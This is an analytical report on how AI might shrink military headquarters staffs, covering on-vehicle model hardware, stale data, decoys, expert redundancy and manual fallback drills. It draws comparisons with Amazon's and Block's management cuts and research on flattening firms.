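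A copy of the model kept in the command post keeps running if an enemy cuts the cable, but an order to stop using the supplier's products covers that copy too. The appeals court also thought it mattered that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

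### What fits in a vehicle

An author with a background in military cyber operations argues in War on the Rocks that units should control the models they fight with. He regards any data centre that a unit can't reach as a weakness, even if the military owns it. As a hobby, he runs dozens of AI agents in his Maryland basement on six graphics cards, a stack of Mac minis and some old gaming laptops. The agents use Qwen3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 27 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its answers.

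The number of parameters largely decides what hardware a model needs. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes of memory. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, usually at some cost in accuracy, and the text that the model is working on needs extra room. Commercial hardware from 2024 and 2025 gives a rough idea of what a vehicle could carry:

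| | Mac mini (M4 Pro) | One RTX 5090 graphics card | Sixteen RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Up to 64 GB | 32 GB | 512 GB |
| Maximum power | About 140 watts | 575 watts, plus the computer around it | 9.2 kilowatts, plus the computers |
| Model it could hold at 4 bits | 27 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters | Barely 1 trillion parameters |

Speed depends largely on how fast the hardware can read its memory, because a model of this kind reads all its parameters for each short piece of text it writes. The Mac mini can read 273 gigabytes a second, so with the compressed model it can write at most 20 pieces a second, or a page in a little over half a minute. The graphics card could write the page in about five seconds.

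Almost all this electricity turns into heat. A computer with one such card gives off nearly a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater, and running it all day takes roughly 8 to 10 litres of diesel. Sixteen cards would need a large generator and serious cooling, which a headquarters trying to hide wants to avoid. Apple rates the Mac mini for air temperatures up to 35°C, and a closed vehicle in the sun easily gets hotter than that. These figures come from manufacturers' ratings and simple arithmetic, not from tests in an army vehicle with dust and vibration. Still, a 27-billion-parameter model clearly fits in a command vehicle, while a trillion-parameter model would probably need its own vehicle.

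Whether the smaller model is good enough depends on the task. The essayist says Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8 fits on a Mac mini and beats a leading Anthropic model from early 2026 on some long tasks. That is one enthusiast's judgement, and nobody has published a comparison on staff work. He also concedes that the leading downloadable models are Chinese. He limits the risk by restricting his agents' tools and keeping a way to switch the agents off. Those limits could stop an agent from deleting a file, but they would offer less protection against slightly bad advice about where to cross a river.

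Even a model that runs perfectly can have old data. The invented brigade burns about 8,300 gallons of fuel an hour on the move. Six hours after it loses contact with its supply battalion, the last recorded stock is about 50,000 gallons too high, a quarter of the original 200,000. An agent can subtract the expected consumption, but that estimate will be wrong if half the vehicles stopped at a blocked road or a convoy was lost. Each figure therefore needs a timestamp, and somebody has to ask for new ones by voice radio or send a driver.

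The US Army has begun work on AI for isolated units through Project ARIA (Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence). One part is a "model armory", a shared library from which soldiers draw models as they would weapons. In an example from Federal News Network's *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force*, a unit asks for a model that recognises particular vehicles in its region and weather, and the library then keeps that version for other units to adapt.

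An executive at webAI, one of the companies involved, said that cloud services for running models do not transfer well to the field. Units would need a network in which their computers share models and data directly, which he said barely exists yet in the military or commercial market. The Army expects ARIA's teams to deliver full capability within a year.

A unit also has to download its model before it loses the connection. Downloading 13.5 gigabytes takes about 18 minutes at 100 megabits a second, but 30 hours at one megabit a second. Models that only recognise vehicles are usually much smaller than language models, so they are easier to download over a slow connection.

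### False data and too few doubters

In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, rated the service's new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), "very high risk" because an adversary might gain lasting access without anyone detecting it, according to a memo quoted in The Sunday Guardian. Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building the network, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli found "critical deficiencies" in its basic security controls. Such an intruder could change a fuel figure or a unit's position, and every agent that read the altered record would plan with false data.

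Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir denied that its own platform had any of the vulnerabilities. The Army's chief information officer said the service had worked with the developer to reduce the risks (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August 2026 security teams were scanning new software continuously, and every application went through code scans and a risk assessment before use. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the network's defences during tests. By June the Army was confident enough to choose Anduril's software as the base for extending NGC2 across the force (DefenseScoop, 2026). The memo concerned an early prototype and a possible intrusion, not an actual one. But the assurances come from the Army and its suppliers, so outsiders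 can't tell how much of the risk remains.

An enemy can also mislead a staff without breaking into its systems. War on the Rocks warns that decoy formations and spoofed signals could leave an understaffed headquarters "very efficient at processing a corrupted picture of the battlefield". Suppose the enemy keeps its real tanks at the northern crossing, puts inflatable ones opposite the brigade's southern crossing, and transmits the radio traffic of a tank battalion from there. A drone image and a radio bearing agree, so the software reports a strong defence in the south, and the brigade switches to the northern crossing.

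An analyst might notice that decoy tanks have left no tracks and that no fuel trucks visit them, but only if the analyst has time to look. Suppose the software reports 200 sightings a day, ten of them decoys, and a proper check takes six minutes. Five analysts could check them all in four hours each. If each check of a decoy has a 30 per cent chance of exposing the trick, they have a 97 per cent chance of discovering it. One analyst working four hours can check only a fifth of the sightings, and has about a 46 per cent chance. The calculation treats the checks as independent, so it overstates the larger team's chance if the decoys are good enough to fool everyone.

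Large staffs also fall for decoys. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to help convince the German high command that the main invasion would come at Calais. Wooden copies of American rocket launchers drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles, Ukrainian officials said in a 2022 Washington Post report. Neither case involved a staff that relied on AI. Software might do better than people at some checks, such as comparing a month of images to see whether a tank ever moves. A headquarters can reduce the risk by keeping at least one source that the enemy would have to deceive separately, such as a patrol, and an officer whose job is to ask for its reports.

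### How many experts are enough?

Suppose a headquarters has six essential functions with one expert each, and each expert has a 10 per cent chance of being killed, wounded or out of contact during an operation. The chance that all six functions stay covered is only 53 per cent (0.9⁶). With two experts for each function, the chance of losing both experts in a given function is 1 per cent, so the chance that all six stay covered rises to 94 per cent (0.99⁶).

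The main argument for a smaller command post is that it may be harder to find. If that halves the risk to each person from 10 per cent to 5, six experts keep every function covered 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶), much better than 53 per cent but still well short of the larger staff's 94. To match the larger staff, the smaller post would have to cut each person's risk to 1 per cent.

These figures assume that people are lost independently, which isn't true if one missile can kill both intelligence officers in the same vehicle. Where the second expert works can matter more than having one:

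| Arrangement, with a 10 per cent risk to each person | People | All six functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| One expert for each function, all in different places | 6 | 53% |
| Two for each function, with each pair in one vehicle | 12 | 53% |
| Two for each function, all in different places | 12 | 94% |
| Two sites, each with all six functions | 12 | 99% |

In the second row, the six extra people add nothing, because each strike removes both members of a pair. In the last row, a strike disables a whole site, but the other site can do everything. AWS's losses in Bahrain resembled those in the second row, since damage reached several zones that were supposed to back one another up.

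Generalists can provide similar protection with fewer people. If a seventh officer can stand in for any one missing expert, all six functions stay covered 85 per cent of the time. A second such officer raises this to 96 per cent, slightly better than twelve specialists in different places. An experienced operations officer might be able to cover logistics or personnel, especially with a good model to look things up. Standing in for an electronic warfare specialist would be much harder, and a generalist who relies on the model is less able to catch its mistakes.

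AI can also add a person the headquarters can't do without. A former senior military official guessed in an interview with Defense One that perhaps only one or two company staff are on site to help military users. If one technician is the only person who can repair the system, the six functions become seven, and the chance of keeping them all falls from 53 to 48 per cent.

### Practising without the software

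US Army units plan for lost communications by listing a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency way to send each kind of message. A headquarters could make a similar list for staff work: an AI model on a distant server, then a smaller model in the command vehicle, then a spreadsheet, then a printed table and a pencil. The last two work only if officers still know how to use them, and those skills fade without practice.

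Some current habits make it harder for staff to stay able to work without AI. One Pentagon official told Vincent that members of the official's team must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The rule is meant to make people learn the tools. A similar rule could require them to produce one estimate a month without AI.

In a useful drill, the trainer would switch off the agents without warning halfway through the war game. The staff would have to finish the order from their last printed estimates and reach the battalions only by voice radio. The trainer could plant one error in the data beforehand, such as a fuel figure that is six hours old, and record whether anyone finds it and how late the order is. A second drill could remove the logistics captain instead of the agents. The essay on unit-controlled models proposes a related test in which commanders cut the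 agents off from outside control and check whether they still act within their orders.

The published trials are a poor substitute for such a drill. At Nellis, the Air Force compared software with people planning without it, but did not report what happens when people who rely on the software lose it. The 4th Infantry Division trained under real jamming in Colorado, but the reported results were more about dispersal and communications than planning by hand.

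The staff's size also limits what it can do by hand. If the original brigade staff of 100 needs 12 hours to write an order without AI, a staff of 70 needs about 17 hours, even if the work divides evenly. The extra five hours exceed the four that the executive officer set aside for delays, so an order due at 22:00 would go out after 23:00 even if nothing else went wrong, and the battalions would lose about an hour of their own planning time. The smaller staff could meet the deadline by developing one course of action instead of two and issuing a shorter order, if the commander has decided beforehand which parts it can leave out.

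## What happened when companies removed managers and cited AI?

No army has publicly reported what happened after it replaced staff officers with AI, so companies that removed managers are the closest comparison. Amazon and Block, a payments company, have together cut about 34,000 jobs since October 2025, but neither has published evidence that software took over the managers' work. Older research found that removing managers can leave the person at the top with more decisions to make.

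### Managers and staff officers

A middle manager supervises people and reports to a more senior manager. The job usually includes hiring, assigning work, coaching, judging performance and settling disputes. Middle managers also pass information between their staff and senior managers, coordinate with other teams and review proposals before senior managers see them.

Staff officers do much of that last group of tasks, but they don't command anyone in the fighting units, so the comparison is only partial. In the invented brigade, the closest equivalent of a middle manager is the major who heads the logistics section and corrects the captain's work. The captain is more like what companies call an individual contributor, someone who does the work without managing others. Companies that remove managers are flattening, so their experience is better evidence about the effects of losing the major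 than of losing the captain.

Span of control, the number of people who report directly to one superior, determines how many managers an organisation needs. Suppose a company has 4,096 front-line workers, and each manager spends 20 hours a week on the people who report to them:

| Span of control | Layers of managers | Managers | Time for each person per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 5 hours |
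| 8 | 4 | 585 | 2½ hours |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 1¼ hours |

Doubling each manager's direct reports from 8 to 16 removes more than half the managers but only one layer of management. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's AI team has 50 employees per manager. At that ratio, each employee would get 24 minutes a week with their manager, so most coaching and checking would have to come from colleagues or software, or not happen.

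### Amazon's changing reasons

Amazon began flattening its management before it cited AI as a reason. In September 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each senior leader's organisation to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15 per cent by the end of March 2025. In the message, which Amazon published, he complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings" and of long lines of managers who felt they had to review a topic. He mentioned generative AI only as a growing business.

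By early March 2025, Jassy said that Amazon had already beaten the target, according to Fortune (2025). This does not show how many managers left, because a company can also raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers by reclassifying managers. If a department with 100 managers and 800 individual contributors reclassifies 12 of the managers as individual contributors, its ratio rises by 15 per cent, from 8 to 9.2, without anyone leaving.

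The best-known estimate of the number of managers affected, 13,834, comes from the bank Morgan Stanley. According to Entrepreneur, the bank assumed that 7 per cent of Amazon's workforce, or 105,770 people, were managers, and expected 91,936 to remain. Dividing 105,770 by 1.15 gives almost the same number, so the estimate is only Amazon's target applied to an assumed number of managers.

The large cuts came later, and the explanations for them varied:

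| Date | Posts cut | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | None yet | Jassy predicts that AI will reduce the number of people needed for some jobs |
| 28 October 2025 | About 14,000 | Fewer layers, with AI described as a reason to be leaner |
| 30 October 2025 | The same 14,000 | Jassy says the reason is "culture" |
| January 2026 | About 16,000 | Fewer layers and less bureaucracy |
| October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | A structure that suits the company's priorities |
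| December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | The company's priorities again |

In the October 2025 message, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, called this generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet, according to Retail Dive. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He said fast growth had left Amazon with too many people and layers, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). In her message about the January cuts (Amazon, 2026), Galetti did not give AI as a reason. In October 2026 Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, blamed over-hiring during the pandemic for the 30,000 lost jobs, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon makes fresh job cuts, mainly in retail division*.

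These reasons can all be partly true, since a company can hire too many people, add too many layers as a result, and expect AI to make some of them unnecessary later. But only the last reason would help an army judge AI, and Jassy explicitly set it aside. By December 2026 Amazon still had not attributed its latest cuts to AI replacing employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Slashes More White-Collar Roles in Stores and HR Before Holidays* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, lists the teams affected in that round.

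The cuts also fell on people who were not managers. Amazon gave Washington state the job titles of 2,200 people it laid off there in January. Software engineers were the largest group, followed by product managers, project managers and other engineers, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington*. Many product and project managers run work without supervising anyone. Much of the round was ordinary downsizing, although Amazon described it as removing layers.

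Valinsky (2026), in *Amazon is laying off 16,000 employees as AI battle intensifies*, calculates that the two large rounds of layoffs came to about 9 per cent of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees. The number who left is probably lower, because Amazon gave most affected American staff 90 days to find another job inside the company. It also kept hiring in areas it considered strategic. Measuring the effect would require staff numbers from before and after, the same baseline that GAO could not find at the Pentagon.

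### The outdated wiki

Amazon wanted faster decisions and promised them in its messages. The messages contain no measure of speed, so outsiders can't tell whether it succeeded. Outsiders know more about errors, because some errors stopped customers from shopping.

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in one week, one of which lasted about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a dispute about the cause. The Financial Times saw an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and a later version without that reference. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

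The two sides also disagree about the remedy. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* repeats the Financial Times report that experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. But according to CNBC, the executive in charge of retail systems wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to its most critical changes.

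Nobody has shown that the job cuts caused any of these failures. Amazon had outages before it cut managers, and the engineer might have trusted the wiki even in a fully staffed team. Still, a headquarters should recognise the incident that Amazon admits to. The advice was plausible but relied on an out-of-date record, and the engineer apparently had no colleague at hand who knew. The brigade would make the same mistake if an AI agent counted the fuel in the broken tankers.

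### Block's case against hierarchy

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, tied the decision directly to AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams", as Fortune (2026) reports. Of the large cases, this is the clearest example of a company naming AI as the reason at the time.

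Block's cuts may have had other causes. The company had been restructuring since 2024 because its share price lagged, and it had already cut jobs in several smaller rounds, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Parameter, a minor financial site, puts Block's workforce at about 3,835 in 2019 and 13,000 at its peak in 2023. If those figures are right, Block had lost some 3,000 people before the February cut, and was still about 50% larger after it than in 2019. Block may simply have hired too many people, and might have shrunk to the same size without AI.

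About a month later, Dorsey and Roelof Botha, of the investment firm Sequoia, explained the new structure in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. Sequoia was an early investor in Block, so neither author is neutral. They trace corporate hierarchy back to armies and describe the Prussian General Staff as "middle management before the term existed", a class of professionals who routed information, worked out decisions in advance and kept a large organisation aligned. They think AI can now do this.

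Their plan depends on what they call a company world model, a continuously updated picture of what everyone is building, what is stuck and where the money goes. Block's employees mostly work remotely, so their decisions and discussions already exist as records that software can read. Each employee would use the model to look up the context that a manager used to provide.

Only three roles would remain. Individual contributors would build and run the systems. A "directly responsible individual" would own one problem, such as the loss of a certain kind of customer, for perhaps 90 days, with authority to draw people from other teams. "Player-coaches" would do technical work and develop the people around them. The directly responsible individual resembles an operations officer who leads a planning team, and a player-coach is not very different from a good section head. The design therefore keeps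 a role similar to a major's but removes the status meetings.

Dorsey and Botha's own evidence weakens their historical argument. They quote Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who helped create the General Staff, as wanting staff officers to supply talents that incompetent generals lacked. Such an officer has to judge the plan and sometimes tell the general that it is wrong, which a system that only carries information between people would not do.

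They also argue that layers exist because a leader can manage only three to eight people. But in their own account of the Roman army, each centurion led ten groups of soldiers and each legion had ten cohorts. The number of units a leader can manage seems to depend on how similar the units are and how often they need help.

Dorsey and Botha say that Block is in the early stages and that parts of the plan will probably break before they work. They give no results for speed, errors or departures. The only immediate effect was on Block's share price, which rose by more than 20 per cent before the market opened the next day, according to Kurtenbach (2026). Investors were judging the expected savings, since nobody could yet have seen how the smaller company worked.

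### AI as a cause and AI as an explanation

If AI made a cut possible, the company should be able to show which of the departed employees' tasks software now does, and that colleagues have not had to take on the rest. Amazon and Block have not published such an account.

Customer service comes closer, because companies can count the questions that software answers. Salesforce cut 4,000 support jobs, and its chief executive said it needed fewer people. But such results may not last. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. These workers were not managers, so the example is more relevant to checking savings than to flattening.

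Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, laid off about 700 people in May 2026 and promised to rebuild around "AI-native" teams, but its chief executive also cited conditions in the crypto market. Oracle stated in a regulatory filing that its adoption of AI had already led to job cuts, but did not say there which jobs. That statement is more credible than a blog post because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Reportedly Hands Pink Slips To 1,000 Workers* reports both cases, along with a total of 131,382 technology layoffs, for all reasons, for the year to early October.

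Executives have incentives both to exaggerate AI's part in cuts and to hide it. Crediting AI lets them promise growth instead of admitting that they hired too many people, and Block's share price shows how investors may respond. But it may also frighten the remaining staff. The reason executives give when they announce cuts is therefore poor evidence of whether AI played a part, as the stated reason was for the Pentagon's cuts.

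Broader data from early 2026 do not suggest that AI had replaced large numbers of managers. Valinsky cites a report by the investment firm Vanguard, which found that jobs highly exposed to AI were growing faster than before the pandemic and faster than other jobs. Roytburg cites Anthropic research, which found that AI could in theory handle 94 per cent of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating about 33 per cent. These findings cover occupations in general, and AI agents have improved since, so the findings can't rule out that AI has replaced managers in particular companies.

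Another study in Roytburg's article is more directly relevant to coordination. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring work, examined 164,000 workers and found that the time they spent on email, messaging and chat more than doubled after they adopted AI tools. Their time for uninterrupted work fell by 9 per cent. If AI were taking over the job of passing information between people, we would expect less messaging. The result doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because companies may adopt AI just when they reorganise or get busier.

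### Who decides when a layer goes

Companies were flattening their hierarchies long before language models. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied more than 300 large American companies from 1986 to 1999. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of layers between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than a quarter. Division heads who moved closer to the top also received higher pay and more long-term incentives, which Rajan and Wulf took as a sign that chief executives were trusting them with more decisions.

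Wulf later combined the company data with interviews and evidence on how chief executives spent their time. In *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), she found that flatter companies could have more control and decision-making at the top, the opposite of what advocates of flattening promise.

This could happen in a headquarters. Suppose each of the brigade's 12 section heads brings the executive officer two disagreements a day. The executive officer settles 21 of the 24 and leaves three to the commander, who spends ten minutes on each, or half an hour a day. If the brigade abolishes the executive officer's post and the sections learn to settle half of the disagreements themselves, the commander has to settle the other 12, four times as many as before, which takes two hours a day.

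Google had a similar experience in 2002, when it removed its engineering managers, according to David Garvin in Harvard Business Review (2013). It abandoned the change within months because too many people were taking expense claims and personal conflicts straight to Larry Page, one of the founders.

Flat structures can still have advantages. Saerom Lee's *The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (2022) compared video game start-ups and found that taller hierarchies tended to hurt creativity but help commercial success, because managers coordinated the work and stopped teams from exploring ideas endlessly. A planning staff needs creativity and coordination at different times. It might work as a flat group while it develops courses of action, then return to its usual layers to write an order whose parts have to agree.

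An organization's size also affects how well it can work with fewer managers. Dorsey and Botha recall that the games company Valve found it hard to extend its flat structure beyond a few hundred people, and that Spotify went back towards conventional management as it grew. A brigade staff of 100 is smaller than that, so it might be able to remove a layer of review without AI. This would be harder for a corps headquarters.

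### Which kind of tool is a language model?

A theory by the economist Luis Garicano helps to explain why technology sometimes pushes decisions down and sometimes pulls them up. Employees solve the problems they can and pass the rest to a manager. The number of employees one manager can support is then:

span = manager's time/(problems passed up by each employee × time per problem)

Suppose each employee faces ten problems a day, solves eight and passes two to a manager, who spends half an hour on each. In an eight-hour day, the manager can deal with 16 problems and so support eight employees. A tool that gives employees better information might let them solve nine. The manager could then support 16 employees, who would also decide more for themselves.

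If a tool instead makes communication easier and cuts the manager's time per problem to a quarter of an hour, the manager can handle 32 problems a day. But employees who can easily get an answer have less reason to work it out themselves, and the manager has less reason to let them. If each employee now sends the manager four problems a day, the manager still supports only eight people and makes twice as many decisions.

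In a 2014 study of American and European manufacturers, Nicholas Bloom, Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that software that gave plant managers and workers better information was associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control, while internal networks that made communication easier were associated with less autonomy. They used differences in the cost of the technologies to check that the tools were affecting the organisation and not just the reverse, but the factories and tools they studied predate language models.

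A language model can be an information tool or a communication tool. A captain who asks one how much fuel a queuing vehicle burns can finish the estimate without consulting the major. Used this way, as an information tool, the model should move decisions to lower ranks. As a communication tool, it can send the commander an hourly summary of every section's work and make it just as easy to send back instructions. The commander may then start correcting fuel estimates that the section could have settled.

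Block's world model is meant to give each employee the context to act alone. But a system that always shows which work is stuck also makes it easier for the chief executive to step in. Agent Network, the Pentagon project that sends options to commanders within seconds, seems more likely to help commanders step in than to help their subordinates act alone. An AI agent that does the work itself fits neither category, and its effect would depend on who has to approve the result.

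Leaders can also choose who makes decisions, as General McChrystal did when he gave local commanders more authority. To find out whether its software moves decisions up or down the chain of command, an army could record who makes each decision for a month before the software arrives and again six months later.

### What a headquarters can borrow

The mechanisms seen in companies probably apply to military headquarters more than the results do. Any organisation can meet a target for the number of managers on paper, and when it abolishes a layer, that layer's decisions still have to be made. Software that relies on old records will mislead both engineers and logistics captains.

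Companies can recover from a mistake more easily than armies can, because a company can advertise for replacements, as Klarna could for customer service staff, while an army has to train its own majors.

Companies also discover their errors sooner than military headquarters do. Amazon knew within hours that customers could not pay. Suppose a company makes 1,000 similar decisions a week, and removing a reviewer raises the share that go wrong from 2 to 3 per cent. It would expect 30 errors a week instead of 20 and would probably notice within a few weeks. A brigade that writes 12 full plans a year would need more than 80 years to write 1,000. Fifty brigades could write that many in 20 months of exercises, but their results could be combined only if they all recorded errors in the same way, and an exercise may not reveal an error that a real enemy would exploit.

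Jassy's argument for fewer reviewers depends on most of Amazon's decisions being what he called "two-way doors", meaning that the company can go back if it chooses wrongly. Much staff work is also reversible. If the captain asks for too little fuel in a routine daily request, the next day's request can correct it, so the major need not check every one. The order that sends the leading battalions across the river is much harder to take back, so the fuel estimate for it is worth half an hour of the major's time.
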